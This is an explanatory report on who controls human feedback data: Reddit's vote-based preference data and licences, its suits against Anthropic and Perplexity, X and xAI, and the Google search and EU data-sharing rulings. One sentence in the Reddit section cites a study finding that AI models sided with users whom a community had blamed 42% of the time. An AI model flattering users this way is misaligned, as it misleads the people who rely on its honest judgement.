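Reddit users judge answers written by other people, rather than by AI models as on Arena. The site opened in 2005 and hosts hundreds of thousands of discussion groups called subreddits, where anyone with an account can vote a post or reply up or down. A reply's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. When several people answer the same question, the scores rank their answers, so a thread contains human feedback as well as text.

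### How votes become preference data

In February 2023 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford University released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It contains 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to the law, and marks which reply in each pair readers seemed to prefer.

A higher score does not by itself show that a reply is better, because early replies have more time to collect votes. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the later reply had the higher score, since that reply had won despite its late start. Suppose the question about blind bats gets three replies:

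| Reply | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P accepts the mistake and explains echoes | 9:00 | 40 |
| Q makes a joke | 10:00 | 15 |
| R corrects the mistake and explains echoes | 12:00 | 120 |

R was posted last and still scored higher than P and Q, which gives two pairs with R as the preferred comment. P also scored higher than Q, but P was posted an hour earlier, so the team would discard that pair.

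A post needed a score of at least 10 to be included, and each reply needed at least 2. The team left out replies from moderators and from the person who asked the question, and took at most 50 replies per post so that a few huge threads would not dominate the data.

Developers can fit a reward model to these pairs as they would to labellers' comparisons. Anthropic had already done something similar in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), training preference models first on votes from Reddit and other sites and then on comparisons from paid workers.

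Votes are a rough substitute for a labeller's judgement. A labeller reads both answers, while a Reddit user may vote for one reply without seeing the other. People vote for jokes, for opinions they share and for stories they enjoy, and most voters on legal advice are not lawyers. The timing rule doesn't remove every advantage, because a reply that gets a few quick votes moves up the page and attracts more. The dataset's creators warn that the votes reflect how helpful a reply seemed, not whether it was harmful. Because people wrote the replies, the data is not on-policy for any model.

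Reddit votes have one advantage over Arena's for research on flattery, because most of the voters did not ask the question. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) used a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had blamed the person asking, eight AI models took that person's side 42% of the time.

### How access closed

Two months after the Stanford release, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which other programs use to fetch posts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that Reddit did not need to give valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. From July 2023 the price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, expected a bill of about $20 million a year and shut the app down. Non-commercial use stayed free up to 100 requests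 a minute.

Many researchers had never needed the API, because they used Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner began building in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner et al., 2020) describes 5.6 billion comments and 651 million posts, and reports that more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the archive. Pushshift let students search years of discussion in minutes. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later restored it only for use by volunteer moderators. Old copies still circulate on file-sharing networks, but university lawyers may not let staff use them.

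Reddit now directs academics to Reddit for Researchers, a programme for non-commercial work that it began testing in 2024. An independent safety group without a university partner may not qualify. Since late 2025, new API users have also needed Reddit's approval.

Reddit's terms restrict researchers more than its price does. Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). Copying them all at 100 per request would take 270 million requests, which would cost about $65,000 at the 2023 price or take about five years at the free rate. A safety group rarely needs that much. If Reddit approved, the group could fetch a million comments in 100 minutes for free.

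Reddit's API terms give no right to train an AI model on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. An approved researcher could therefore count how often voters reward flattery, but would need many people's permission to fit a reward model to the same votes. Reddit can also refuse to let researchers copy large parts of the site, whatever they offer to pay. In practice, these restrictions exclude researchers even if Reddit grants no one an exclusive licence.

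Nobody seems to have counted the research projects that the 2023 changes ended. The Stanford dataset is still online, so the greatest loss is probably newer data. Researchers cannot easily update the dataset to see, for example, whether voters have become more tolerant of answers that read like a chatbot's.

### The licences and the claim that they are exclusive

Reddit disclosed its first large data licences in February 2024, in the filing for its stock market listing the following month. It had signed them that January, for terms of two to three years and a total of $203 million, and expected to receive at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. News reports put Google's share at $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a similar agreement in May 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

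These deals appear not to be exclusive, though some commentators have called them that. Even over the full three years, Google's reported fee comes to $180 million, which leaves $23 million from other customers before OpenAI signed. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity, an AI search company, names both OpenAI and Google as companies with agreements. Reddit also could not sell anyone the sole rights to its users' posts, because its user agreement gives it only a non-exclusive licence. Users still own their posts and can publish them elsewhere.

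The idea that Reddit's licences are exclusive probably comes partly from web search. In July 2024 Reddit told nearly all web crawlers not to access its site, and for a time Google was the only major search engine showing new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that this was part of its deal with Google. It said it had talked to several search companies, and that some could not or would not make enforceable promises about using posts for AI. In principle, anyone who accepted Reddit's conditions could get a licence.

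### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for copying its forums to train Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, sets out five claims, none of them for copyright infringement:

- **Breach of contract:** Anthropic allegedly broke Reddit's user agreement, which restricts scraping.
- **Trespass to chattels:** Its bots allegedly interfered with Reddit's property, in this case its servers.
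- **Interference with contract:** The copying allegedly undermined privacy promises that Reddit had made to its users.
- **Unjust enrichment:** Anthropic allegedly profited unfairly from the data.
- **Unfair competition:** This claim rests on a California business law.

Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company had said it was blocking them.

Anthropic argued that the case was really about copying, and so fell under federal copyright law. This mattered because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is not a defence to breach of contract. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court, finding that each claim involved something besides copying, such as the burden on Reddit's servers or the broken terms of access.

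Thompson's order settled only which court would hear Reddit's case, though parts of it read as though Reddit had already proved its claims. Anthropic's lawyer told the judge that Reddit's contract theory was "an allegation of a bargain". As of late September, Anthropic had not had to answer the allegations on their merits, and the case appears to have still been undecided in December 2026.

### The suit against Perplexity and the scrapers

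Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine, which searches the web and writes a summary with citations. Reddit sued it in New York in October 2025, together with three companies that sell scraping services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit says the three scraping companies, blocked from its own site, copied its posts from Google's search results. It says they opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

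To catch Perplexity, Reddit published a test post that only Google's search engine could read. Perplexity's answers soon included the post's contents. Reddit also says that it had already told Perplexity to stop, after which Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold.

The main claims rely on a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical barriers to copyrighted works. The barrier here was Google's SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to tell people from bots.

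The defendants' answers differ. Perplexity says that buying scraped data does not break this law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi's founder objects in a company statement (2026) that Reddit wants to make money from what millions of people posted freely. Oxylabs says nobody should claim to own public data that isn't theirs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Masnick (2026) writes in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that SerpApi was scraping Google, and that none of the companies sued had signed Reddit's deal with Google.

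Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead at the end of July 2026 (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he reasoned that a barrier can control access even if people can read the same page freely, just as a door with facial recognition can open for residents and stay shut to strangers. SerpApi could be liable for supplying a tool to get around the barrier, and Perplexity for using it.

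Reddit's licence to Google helped Reddit here against companies that had never signed it. Google had lost the first stage of its own case against SerpApi in California, partly because it had not described the terms of its licences. Reddit described terms that limited how Google could use the posts and required protection against unauthorized access.

Engelmayer dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were really about copying. Thompson had let claims with the same names stand against Anthropic. The facts differ, since Anthropic allegedly broke the rules of Reddit's own site while Perplexity's data came through Google, but the two rulings also show that the law is unsettled.

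The New York case was still going in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Reddit had objected because the firm used to work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

Both cases matter to researchers who scrape, because a good purpose doesn't release them from a contract, and the law against bypassing technical barriers has no general exception for safety research. A university that got around a CAPTCHA to collect threads could face similar claims, though Reddit would gain little money by suing it.

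### Who needs whom

The lawsuits also affect what Reddit can charge. Engelmayer accepted, for now, that SerpApi's tool may have cost Reddit a licence fee, because Perplexity had no reason to pay for posts it could get elsewhere. The earlier bargaining formula implies that the price of a licence rises with the legal risk to scrapers. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* draws the same conclusion from the ruling. Perplexity made a similar point early on, calling the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's talks with Google and OpenAI in a reply quoted in the news report *Lawsuit*.

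Reddit would find it hard to threaten Google, because Google also sends it visitors, who are probably worth more to Reddit than the licence fee. Google pays $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Huffman says that the app and logged-in users bring in over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so everyone else accounts for at most about $169 million of that advertising. If visitors from Google produce even a tenth of the $169 million, they earn Reddit more than the licence does.

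Google has been sending Reddit fewer visitors, partly because its AI now answers many questions on the results page, sometimes using Reddit posts. Other publishers complain about this too. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October, and that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, warned that its daily audience of 130 million could shrink by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year.

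Reddit's response is to require people to log in for most content, which it planned to start testing outside the United States before the end of 2026. People who follow a link from a search engine or a friend will still see the linked page. Reddit says that most unauthorized scraping takes place outside the logged-in part of the site, so the change should make scraping harder. It should also make Reddit less dependent on Google in the long run, although Reddit's shares fell 18% after the announcement. The change also removes another way for researchers without approved access to collect Reddit conversations.

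The AI companies also have some advantages. They already hold years of old Reddit posts, from licences or earlier scraping, and Reddit cannot remove what a trained model has learned from them. But they lack a supply of new posts. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, stresses that its collection of human preferences is "extremely vast and fresh".

Licences signed in January 2024 for two or three years would expire by January 2027. In July 2026, 中财网's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026) relayed a report that Reddit was reconsidering its deal with Google and that talks had stalled over renewal terms. According to the article, Google has a reason to settle, which is to keep the data from going to competitors, but that reason looks weak because OpenAI already has a licence. Reddit does not appear to have announced a renewal since.

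Investors make it harder for Reddit to hold out. Although sales had risen 61%, its shares fell 21% after its next results, when it announced no new data licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). But Reddit doesn't need the licence money to keep operating, since all its non-advertising income, including licences, came to $48 million in the third quarter, about 5% of revenue.

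Researchers gain nothing directly if Reddit wins better terms. If Google pays more, Reddit may even become more careful about giving researchers free access, because a leaked copy would threaten a more valuable business.

### X and xAI under one owner

X, formerly Twitter, went further than Reddit by joining an AI developer. In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought X in a share deal that valued X at $33 billion. Musk said the companies would combine their data, models and computing power. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

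X's posts come with likes, replies and reposts, which are noisier feedback than Reddit's votes because they seldom compare answers to the same question. But people also ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, questions in public threads, where others like, dispute or correct its answers. This gives xAI feedback on its own current model. No forum licence gives Google or OpenAI the same feedback on theirs.

Reddit has to set a price that Google and OpenAI will pay, and negotiate again when the contracts end. xAI owns X, so it doesn't need a licence to use X's posts. X also has a reason not to sell them to other AI companies, because that would help its parent company's competitors. In June 2025, about two months after X and xAI merged, X changed its terms to forbid developers from using its API or posts to train foundation models, so an AI company that wants to buy the data now has to persuade X to sell it.

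Researchers had lost most of their access before the merger. Twitter ended free use of its API in 2023, and its packages for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year, about the price Lambert gives for a small labelling contract. Later that year, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, surveyed researchers and counted 30 cancelled projects on the platform, 47 that had stalled and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The survey covered only researchers who chose to answer, so it can't show what share of all projects were affected.

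## The Google search case and the order to share user data

Reddit and X can refuse to share their data, but Google has partly lost that right. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally kept its monopoly in web search. He later ordered Google to give competitors some of its records of how people search. The case is the closest legal parallel to a dispute over human feedback data, because exclusive contracts had given Google most of the data on user behaviour that search engines learn from.

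### What a click teaches

Suppose someone types "how do bats find food" into a search engine. They skip the first result, a quiz, click on the second, a museum's page, and do not return to the results. This suggests that the museum's page suits the question better than the quiz. One visit is weak evidence, but the same pattern over thousands of visits gives the search engine a reason to move the museum's page up.

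Several Google systems learn this way. Navboost counts the clicks that pages received for each query over the past 13 months. Glue records more, including the user's location and device, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed on the results page. Google uses this data at every step of a search, according to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

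A click is weaker evidence than a labeller's comparison of two answers. People click before they have read the page, and they favour the top results. A click also reveals little about whether the page is accurate. Google therefore pays people to score search results, and a newer ranking system, RankEmbed, learns from both those scores and search logs.

But clicks are easier for a competitor to reuse than ratings of a chatbot's answers. The museum's page is the same whether Google or Microsoft's Bing lists it, so Bing could learn directly from Google's clicks. Ratings of ChatGPT's answers are on-policy only for OpenAI's models, because other companies' models write different answers. Forcing OpenAI to share its ratings would therefore probably help rival AI companies less than sharing clicks helps rival search engines.

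### From contracts to data

Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. About half of American searches went through the browsers, apps and search boxes that the contracts covered.

Apple and Mozilla agreed to make Google the default search engine in their browsers. Makers of Android phones signed licences that bundled Google's search apps with other Google apps they wanted, and Mehta found these licences to be exclusive in practice. Phone makers and carriers also signed revenue-sharing agreements that explicitly required exclusivity. In theory they could switch when a contract ended, but Mehta found that they usually renewed without seriously considering another search engine.

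Michael Whinston, who worked with Ilya Segal to extend the theory of exclusive contracts, testified for the government. A rival search engine needs enough users to learn from as well as to cover its costs, and Mehta found that Google's rivals were far behind.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Google's share of US searches in 2020 | About 89%, and 95% on mobile devices |
| Google's daily searches compared with all rivals combined | 9 times as many, and 19 times on mobile devices |
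| Distinct search phrases in a sample of 3.7 million from Google and Bing | 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing |
| Time Bing would need to collect 13 months of Google's user data | Over 17 years |

The third row matters most for quality. Many people search for the weather on Bing, so Bing can learn from their clicks which weather pages they like. If nobody has asked Bing a particular question about bats, it has no clicks to learn from and has to predict which pages people would like based on similar questions.

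Mehta described the loop that Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning, in which data improves the results and better results attract users. The default contracts extend this loop. More users attract more advertisers, and the advertising money pays for more default contracts. Those contracts keep users away from rivals and bring in more data.

Two other findings suggest that success depends on more than the amount of data. RankEmbed gave better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of their training data, so better methods can partly make up for less data. In 2020 Google studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose revenue. Mehta treated this as proof of monopoly power. It also suggests that a rival with better results may struggle to win users while Google remains the default, so sharing data may do little unless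 the contracts change too.

### Which contracts the judgment bans

Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains the judgment's exact wording. Google keeps its Chrome browser, which the government had wanted it to sell. It may also still pay for default placement, because Mehta expected a complete ban to hurt the companies that receive the money.

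The judgment limits the conditions Google can attach to its apps and payments. Google may not require phone makers to install Google Search in order to get its app store or any other Google app. When it pays a company to make Google the default in one place, it may not make the payment depend on the company doing the same elsewhere, so Apple could choose Google for ordinary browsing and another company for private browsing. Default contracts must end after a year, which gives competitors a regular chance to bid.

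These rules also cover Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. Google had asked for looser rules, arguing that it had no market power in AI and that the case was about search. Its proposed wording would have let it withhold Google Maps from phone makers that didn't distribute Gemini. Mehta refused because Google could then use the same methods in AI that it had used in search.

The government also wanted a general ban on "any exclusive contract" for distributing Google's search and AI products. Mehta rejected this as too vague, since American law requires court orders to specify what they forbid. The bans concern how Google's products reach users, so they do not appear to stop Google from paying a labelling company for exclusive rights to a set of preference data.

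### What competitors can get in America

The judgment requires Google to share information about the pages in its web index, such as their addresses, and the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, including queries and clicks. Mehta left out advertising data because the government had not shown how sharing it would increase competition. Gemini conversations and ratings also appear to be outside the order, since neither Glue nor RankEmbed is a chatbot.

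Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or against the companies already in those markets. The Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide which companies qualify, with advice from a technical committee. Google persuaded Mehta to require a new certificate each year, in case a company abandoned its plans once it had the data. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble qualifying.

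Google apparently must supply the data at marginal cost, roughly the cost of serving one more recipient. The judgment also requires Google to supply competitors with finished search results while they build their own systems, at prices no worse than it offers its other customers. Mehta refused to set the price of those results at marginal cost because very cheap results from Google would drive out other suppliers.

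The licence allows a competitor to use the user data to improve its algorithms, provided the purpose is to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product that answers questions on many subjects. This seems to allow an AI company to train a chatbot on the clicks of Google's users, but the company is not allowed to train a language model on the finished search results.

Mehta thought that user data would probably contain very sensitive information even after privacy safeguards were applied. The licence therefore forbids competitors from selling or sharing it without permission from the technical committee or the court.

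A university would not qualify unless it planned to run a competing service. Neither would a typical non-profit safety group, though the criteria do not seem to exclude a non-profit that builds a search engine. A researcher might instead work with a company that has the data. Mehta left room for joint ventures, so the company could ask permission to share the data with the researcher. The request might succeed if the project would test and improve the company's search results. A request for an independent study of the company would be weaker, because the data must be used for the company's product.

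### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

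Google wants the whole verdict overturned. It argues that it won users by competing on quality, and that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins this point, the order to share data will lose its basis. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, so the question was still open in early December 2026.

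Meanwhile, Google and the enforcers disagree about how to carry out the judgment. In late October Google told the trial court that the enforcers were demanding more than Mehta had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). No competitor appears to have received any data yet, more than two years after Mehta found against Google. A lab that needed feedback on a current AI model would have gone through several generations of models in that time.

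### Europe's first attempt at sharing search data

The European Union requires Google to share search data, and no one has to prove an illegal contract first. Its Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines data on what people searched for, what they saw, how it was ranked and what they clicked. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise its users' personal data.

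Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty applied to the company. The dataset had about 30 billion rows each quarter, but almost nobody bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to Google's filter, which released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, found that the filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Competitors could buy the common searches, which they already saw on their own sites, but few of the rare ones they lacked.

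The data was also about four and a half months old on average when buyers received it, because Google published each quarter's searches three months after the quarter ended. Buyers could keep access for at most three years, and Google excluded AI chatbots.

### The 2026 decision on chatbots

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and issued a binding decision on 16 July that set out in detail what Google must do to comply. It did not accuse Google of breaking the law or fine it. AI chatbots that offer search can now apply for the data, and Google must start sharing it in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

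The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, describes a new way to protect users' privacy. Google must first remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that two searches by the same person are hard to link. It then deletes unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords. Finally, it makes details such as location less precise, so that each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

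Under this method, a query that only one person typed can be kept if its words are common. Suppose someone searches "chatbot told me to stop my medicine". Google's old filter would have removed the query unless 29 other people had typed the same words, but the new one might keep it. A safety researcher would want to find such a search, but could not see what the person searched for next because Google shares no search histories.

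Contracts provide the rest of the protection. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and may not pass it on or try to identify anyone. They need an independent audit before they receive the data, another within six months, and then one every year. Google must wait at least seven days after each search before sharing the data, and each recipient can have access for up to five years.

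The decision limits how AI companies can use the data. A chatbot's maker may use it to find better web pages for the chatbot to draw on, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. The American licence is looser on this point.

| | American judgment | European decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Companies with a plan to compete in search or search advertising | Search engines, and chatbots with search, that have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU |
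| Other main test | Security standards and no risk to US national security | Two years of service in the EU, or founded less than two years ago with over €50 million in investment |
| Price | Apparently marginal cost | The added cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
| Use in AI | Improving a product that answers questions | Improving search, but not training general-purpose models |
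| Passing data to a university | Only with permission | Not allowed |
| Position in early December 2026 | Under appeal | Sharing due in January 2027, with a court challenge pending |

The European criteria rule out almost every university and safety group. A university cannot apply as a researcher, and a company that has the data cannot lend the university a copy. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers research access.

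### What the European data will cost

Google had wanted to charge according to what the data was worth to buyers, but the Commission tied the price to what sharing costs Google. Under the earlier bargaining formula, a small search engine would have paid more because it has no other source of rare queries, but under the cost-based price it does not.

The price still depends on how many companies take part, because each pays its own setup costs and a portion of the shared costs. If preparing the data costs €6 million and the companies split this equally, six companies would pay €1 million each, while two would pay €3 million each. Google may add a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer is itself big enough to be a gatekeeper, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

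Google calculates the costs itself. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, objects that recipients must pass external audits while nobody outside Google checks its figures for costs or for how much data its filters remove (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). As a customer, DuckDuckGo would benefit from lower prices and more data, but its concern is reasonable because a filter that removed too much made the first dataset nearly useless. The Commission can review the measures every two years, and sooner if the facts change.

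On 29 September Google challenged the decision in an EU court, citing risks to users' privacy, and asked the court to suspend the decision while the case is heard (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. A suspension would delay the January start, perhaps until the case ends.

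### The price of appearing in search results

Google also gets data from websites, whose pages it copies to build its search index. It uses some of this material to train AI models and to write AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, by Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton, argues that this is illegal. Both are competition scholars at Yale University, and Scott Morton was once chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

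Singh and Scott Morton base their argument on tying, which means making one deal conditional on another. A website that wants to appear in Google's results must also let Google use its pages for AI. They say publishers cannot refuse because Google controls most search traffic. This makes Google a monopsonist, a buyer with market power, in the market for publishers' content.

Tying search to AI use saves Google from having to pay sites for the AI use. Suppose visitors from Google are worth 100 to a recipe site, and AI summaries of its recipes cost it 30. If the site must accept both or leave Google, it accepts, because it keeps 70 by staying and gets nothing by leaving. If it could accept search alone, it would keep the full 100 and refuse the AI use unless Google paid it at least 30.

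The size of the harm is uncertain. Singh and Scott Morton cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and about 15% without one. Some of that gap may come from the kind of question, since the questions AI handles well often need only a short answer. Singh and Scott Morton also cite a more sceptical analysis, which found that the summaries cut clicks by 35% but appeared in only about 30% of searches. If all searches normally produced the same number of clicks, the overall loss would be about 10%. Before AI summaries, Google often showed an extract from a website in the same place, which also reduced clicks.

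Google responds that AI Overviews give people quick answers and links to explore further. Since 2023 it has also let websites use a setting, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of training for its Gemini models while staying in search. This weakens the claim that publishers have no choice about training, but when introduced, the setting did not cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search.

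Courts have not yet settled the argument. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg both sued Google in 2025. In December that year, the European Commission began investigating whether Google's use of publishers' content for AI breaks EU competition law. Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a competitive market. The Commission does not appear to have announced a result.

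Singh and Scott Morton propose that publishers should choose separately whether to allow each AI use, and that some should be able to bargain together. Joint bargaining would matter because Google can do without almost any single website. Joint bargaining would also affect forums, whose pages contain people's votes as well as text. Reddit was important enough to get a paid licence from Google, but a small forum would have to accept Google's terms or lose its visitors.

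## Earlier antitrust cases about exclusive or withheld data

Google has to share search data because an American court found that it had broken the law and because Europe has a special statute for the largest platforms. Most companies that hold data face no such ruling or statute, so a rival that wants their data has to rely on ordinary competition law. In the United States, the rival's two main options are to claim that the company stopped others from dealing with the rival (exclusive dealing) or that the company itself would not deal with the rival (refusal to deal). Exclusive dealing claims are usually easier to win.

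### CoStar and the brokers' listings

CoStar runs LoopNet, an online marketplace for commercial property. In 2020 it sued a newer competitor, Commercial Real Estate Exchange (CREXi), accusing it of copying tens of thousands of photographs. CREXi countersued under antitrust law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out CREXi's allegations in *CoStar Group, Inc. v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange, Inc.* (2025).

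The data consists of brokers' own listings, with addresses, prices, floor areas and photographs. CoStar's contracts give it a "non-exclusive" right to use this data, but they also forbid brokers to use LoopNet's content with any other listing service. Several brokers concluded they could not work with CREXi. One thought letting CREXi post her listings would be "some sort of breach of contract".

CREXi also complains that CoStar blocked its competitors, and only its competitors, from viewing the listings on many brokers' own websites, which run on CoStar's software. Brokers who wanted to work with CREXi didn't know about the block and told it to copy their listings from those sites, which it couldn't do. One broker had more than 300 listings that changed daily and kept no list of them anywhere else.

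The trial judge treated the contracts as a refusal to deal and dismissed the antitrust claims. The appeals court disagreed, because CREXi alleged that CoStar kept the brokers from dealing with CREXi. It therefore applied the test for exclusive dealing, which requires an exclusive agreement that forecloses competition in a substantial share of the market.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that a contract can be exclusive in practice even if its terms are non-exclusive. It had never recognized such a claim before, though other appeals courts had.

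On the second part, CREXi alleged that CoStar had 90% of the listing market. Courts generally look for a share of about 65% before they infer monopoly power. CREXi estimated CoStar's share in each city by dividing the value of buildings listed for sale with CoStar by the value of all completed sales, which can overstate the share. If CoStar lists buildings worth $900 million in a city where sales total $1 billion, the estimate is 90%. But if buildings worth $300 million of that never sell, CoStar's listings account for at most 60% of sales. The court left this problem for later and also relied on evidence about prices. For example, CREXi alleged that CoStar raised its average price for new customers by 80% within months of driving another competitor out.

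The Ninth Circuit found only that CREXi's allegations were plausible enough to go forward. CREXi still has to prove them, and the brokers may have misread their contracts. CoStar Group (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the Ninth Circuit should have applied *Trinko*, a 2004 decision that made refusal-to-deal claims harder to win. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, had warned that the ruling let any plaintiff relabel a refusal to deal as exclusive dealing, according to MLex's *CoStar-CREXi appeal ruling undermines US refusal-to-deal protections, tech group says* (2025). CREXi (2026) replied that the Ninth Circuit had applied settled law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Must Face CREXi’s Revived Monopoly Claim as Justices Pass* (2026) reports.

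The relabelling worry is somewhat justified where a company restricts access to its own systems. It is weaker for the brokers' websites, because the brokers owned the listings and anyone except a competitor could read them.

CREXi is seeking damages for lost revenue and profits, according to PYMNTS. No court has ordered CoStar to hand over data. CoStar argues that claims like CREXi's discourage investment in data businesses (Bisnow's *SCOTUS Declines To Review CoStar's Petition To Toss Antitrust Suit*). This argument applies well to the research and photographs that CoStar paid for, but not to listings that brokers wrote. In the summer of 2026, the two companies were still disputing in the trial court whether CREXi's law firm had a conflict of interest (Law360's *Ethical Wall Can't Cure Quinn Emanuel's Conflict, Judge Told*).

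### When an American company may refuse

Even a monopolist may normally choose its customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case. One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement, refused to sell its rival any lift tickets, and turned away the rival's customers who brought vouchers worth the full price. It lost because it had given up immediate sales in order to weaken a competitor.

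Later courts have read this exception narrowly. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, describes three conditions that a court applied when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook for cutting off competing apps:

1. The monopolist used to deal with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the same product to similar customers.
3. It gave up short-term profit, and harming competition is the only conceivable reason.

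Most claims fail the third condition because a company can nearly always offer another reason for its conduct. Slawson gives the example of a cloud company that stops renting computing power to competing AI developers and uses it to improve its own model very slightly. Under the Facebook test, that small improvement might be enough to justify the refusal.

A company that withholds data cannot use quite the same excuse, because it could sell a copy and still use all of the data. But it can cite privacy, trade secrets or the risk that buyers will leak the data, and any of these would probably satisfy a court that followed the Facebook decision.

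The first condition is also a serious obstacle, because OpenAI has never sold its ChatGPT logs to competitors. As the Mercatus Center explains, an earlier deal helps a court judge whether the refusal makes business sense. Without one, the court would also have to set the price and terms itself, which judges are reluctant to do.

PeopleBrowsr, which analysed Twitter posts for businesses, had a contract to buy the "Firehose", the full stream of public tweets, for more than $1 million a year. In 2012 Twitter decided to end the contract and leave PeopleBrowsr to buy from one of a few authorized resellers. PeopleBrowsr sued in California that November, and a judge ordered Twitter to keep supplying the stream for the time being.

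PeopleBrowsr sued Twitter under California's unfair competition law, among other claims, but not under federal antitrust law. The California law also covers conduct that violates the "policy or spirit" of the antitrust laws. Twitter moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to state court in March 2013. The companies settled the next month, so no court decided whether Twitter had acted unlawfully. PeopleBrowsr kept the Firehose until the end of 2013, about 13 months after it sued, and then had to use a reseller.

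Under the Facebook test, PeopleBrowsr would have met the first condition, and perhaps the second, since Twitter still supplied the stream to others. It would probably have failed the third, because dealing with a few resellers is simpler than managing many direct customers. A data buyer in that position would do better to negotiate a long notice period at the start than to rely on a lawsuit.

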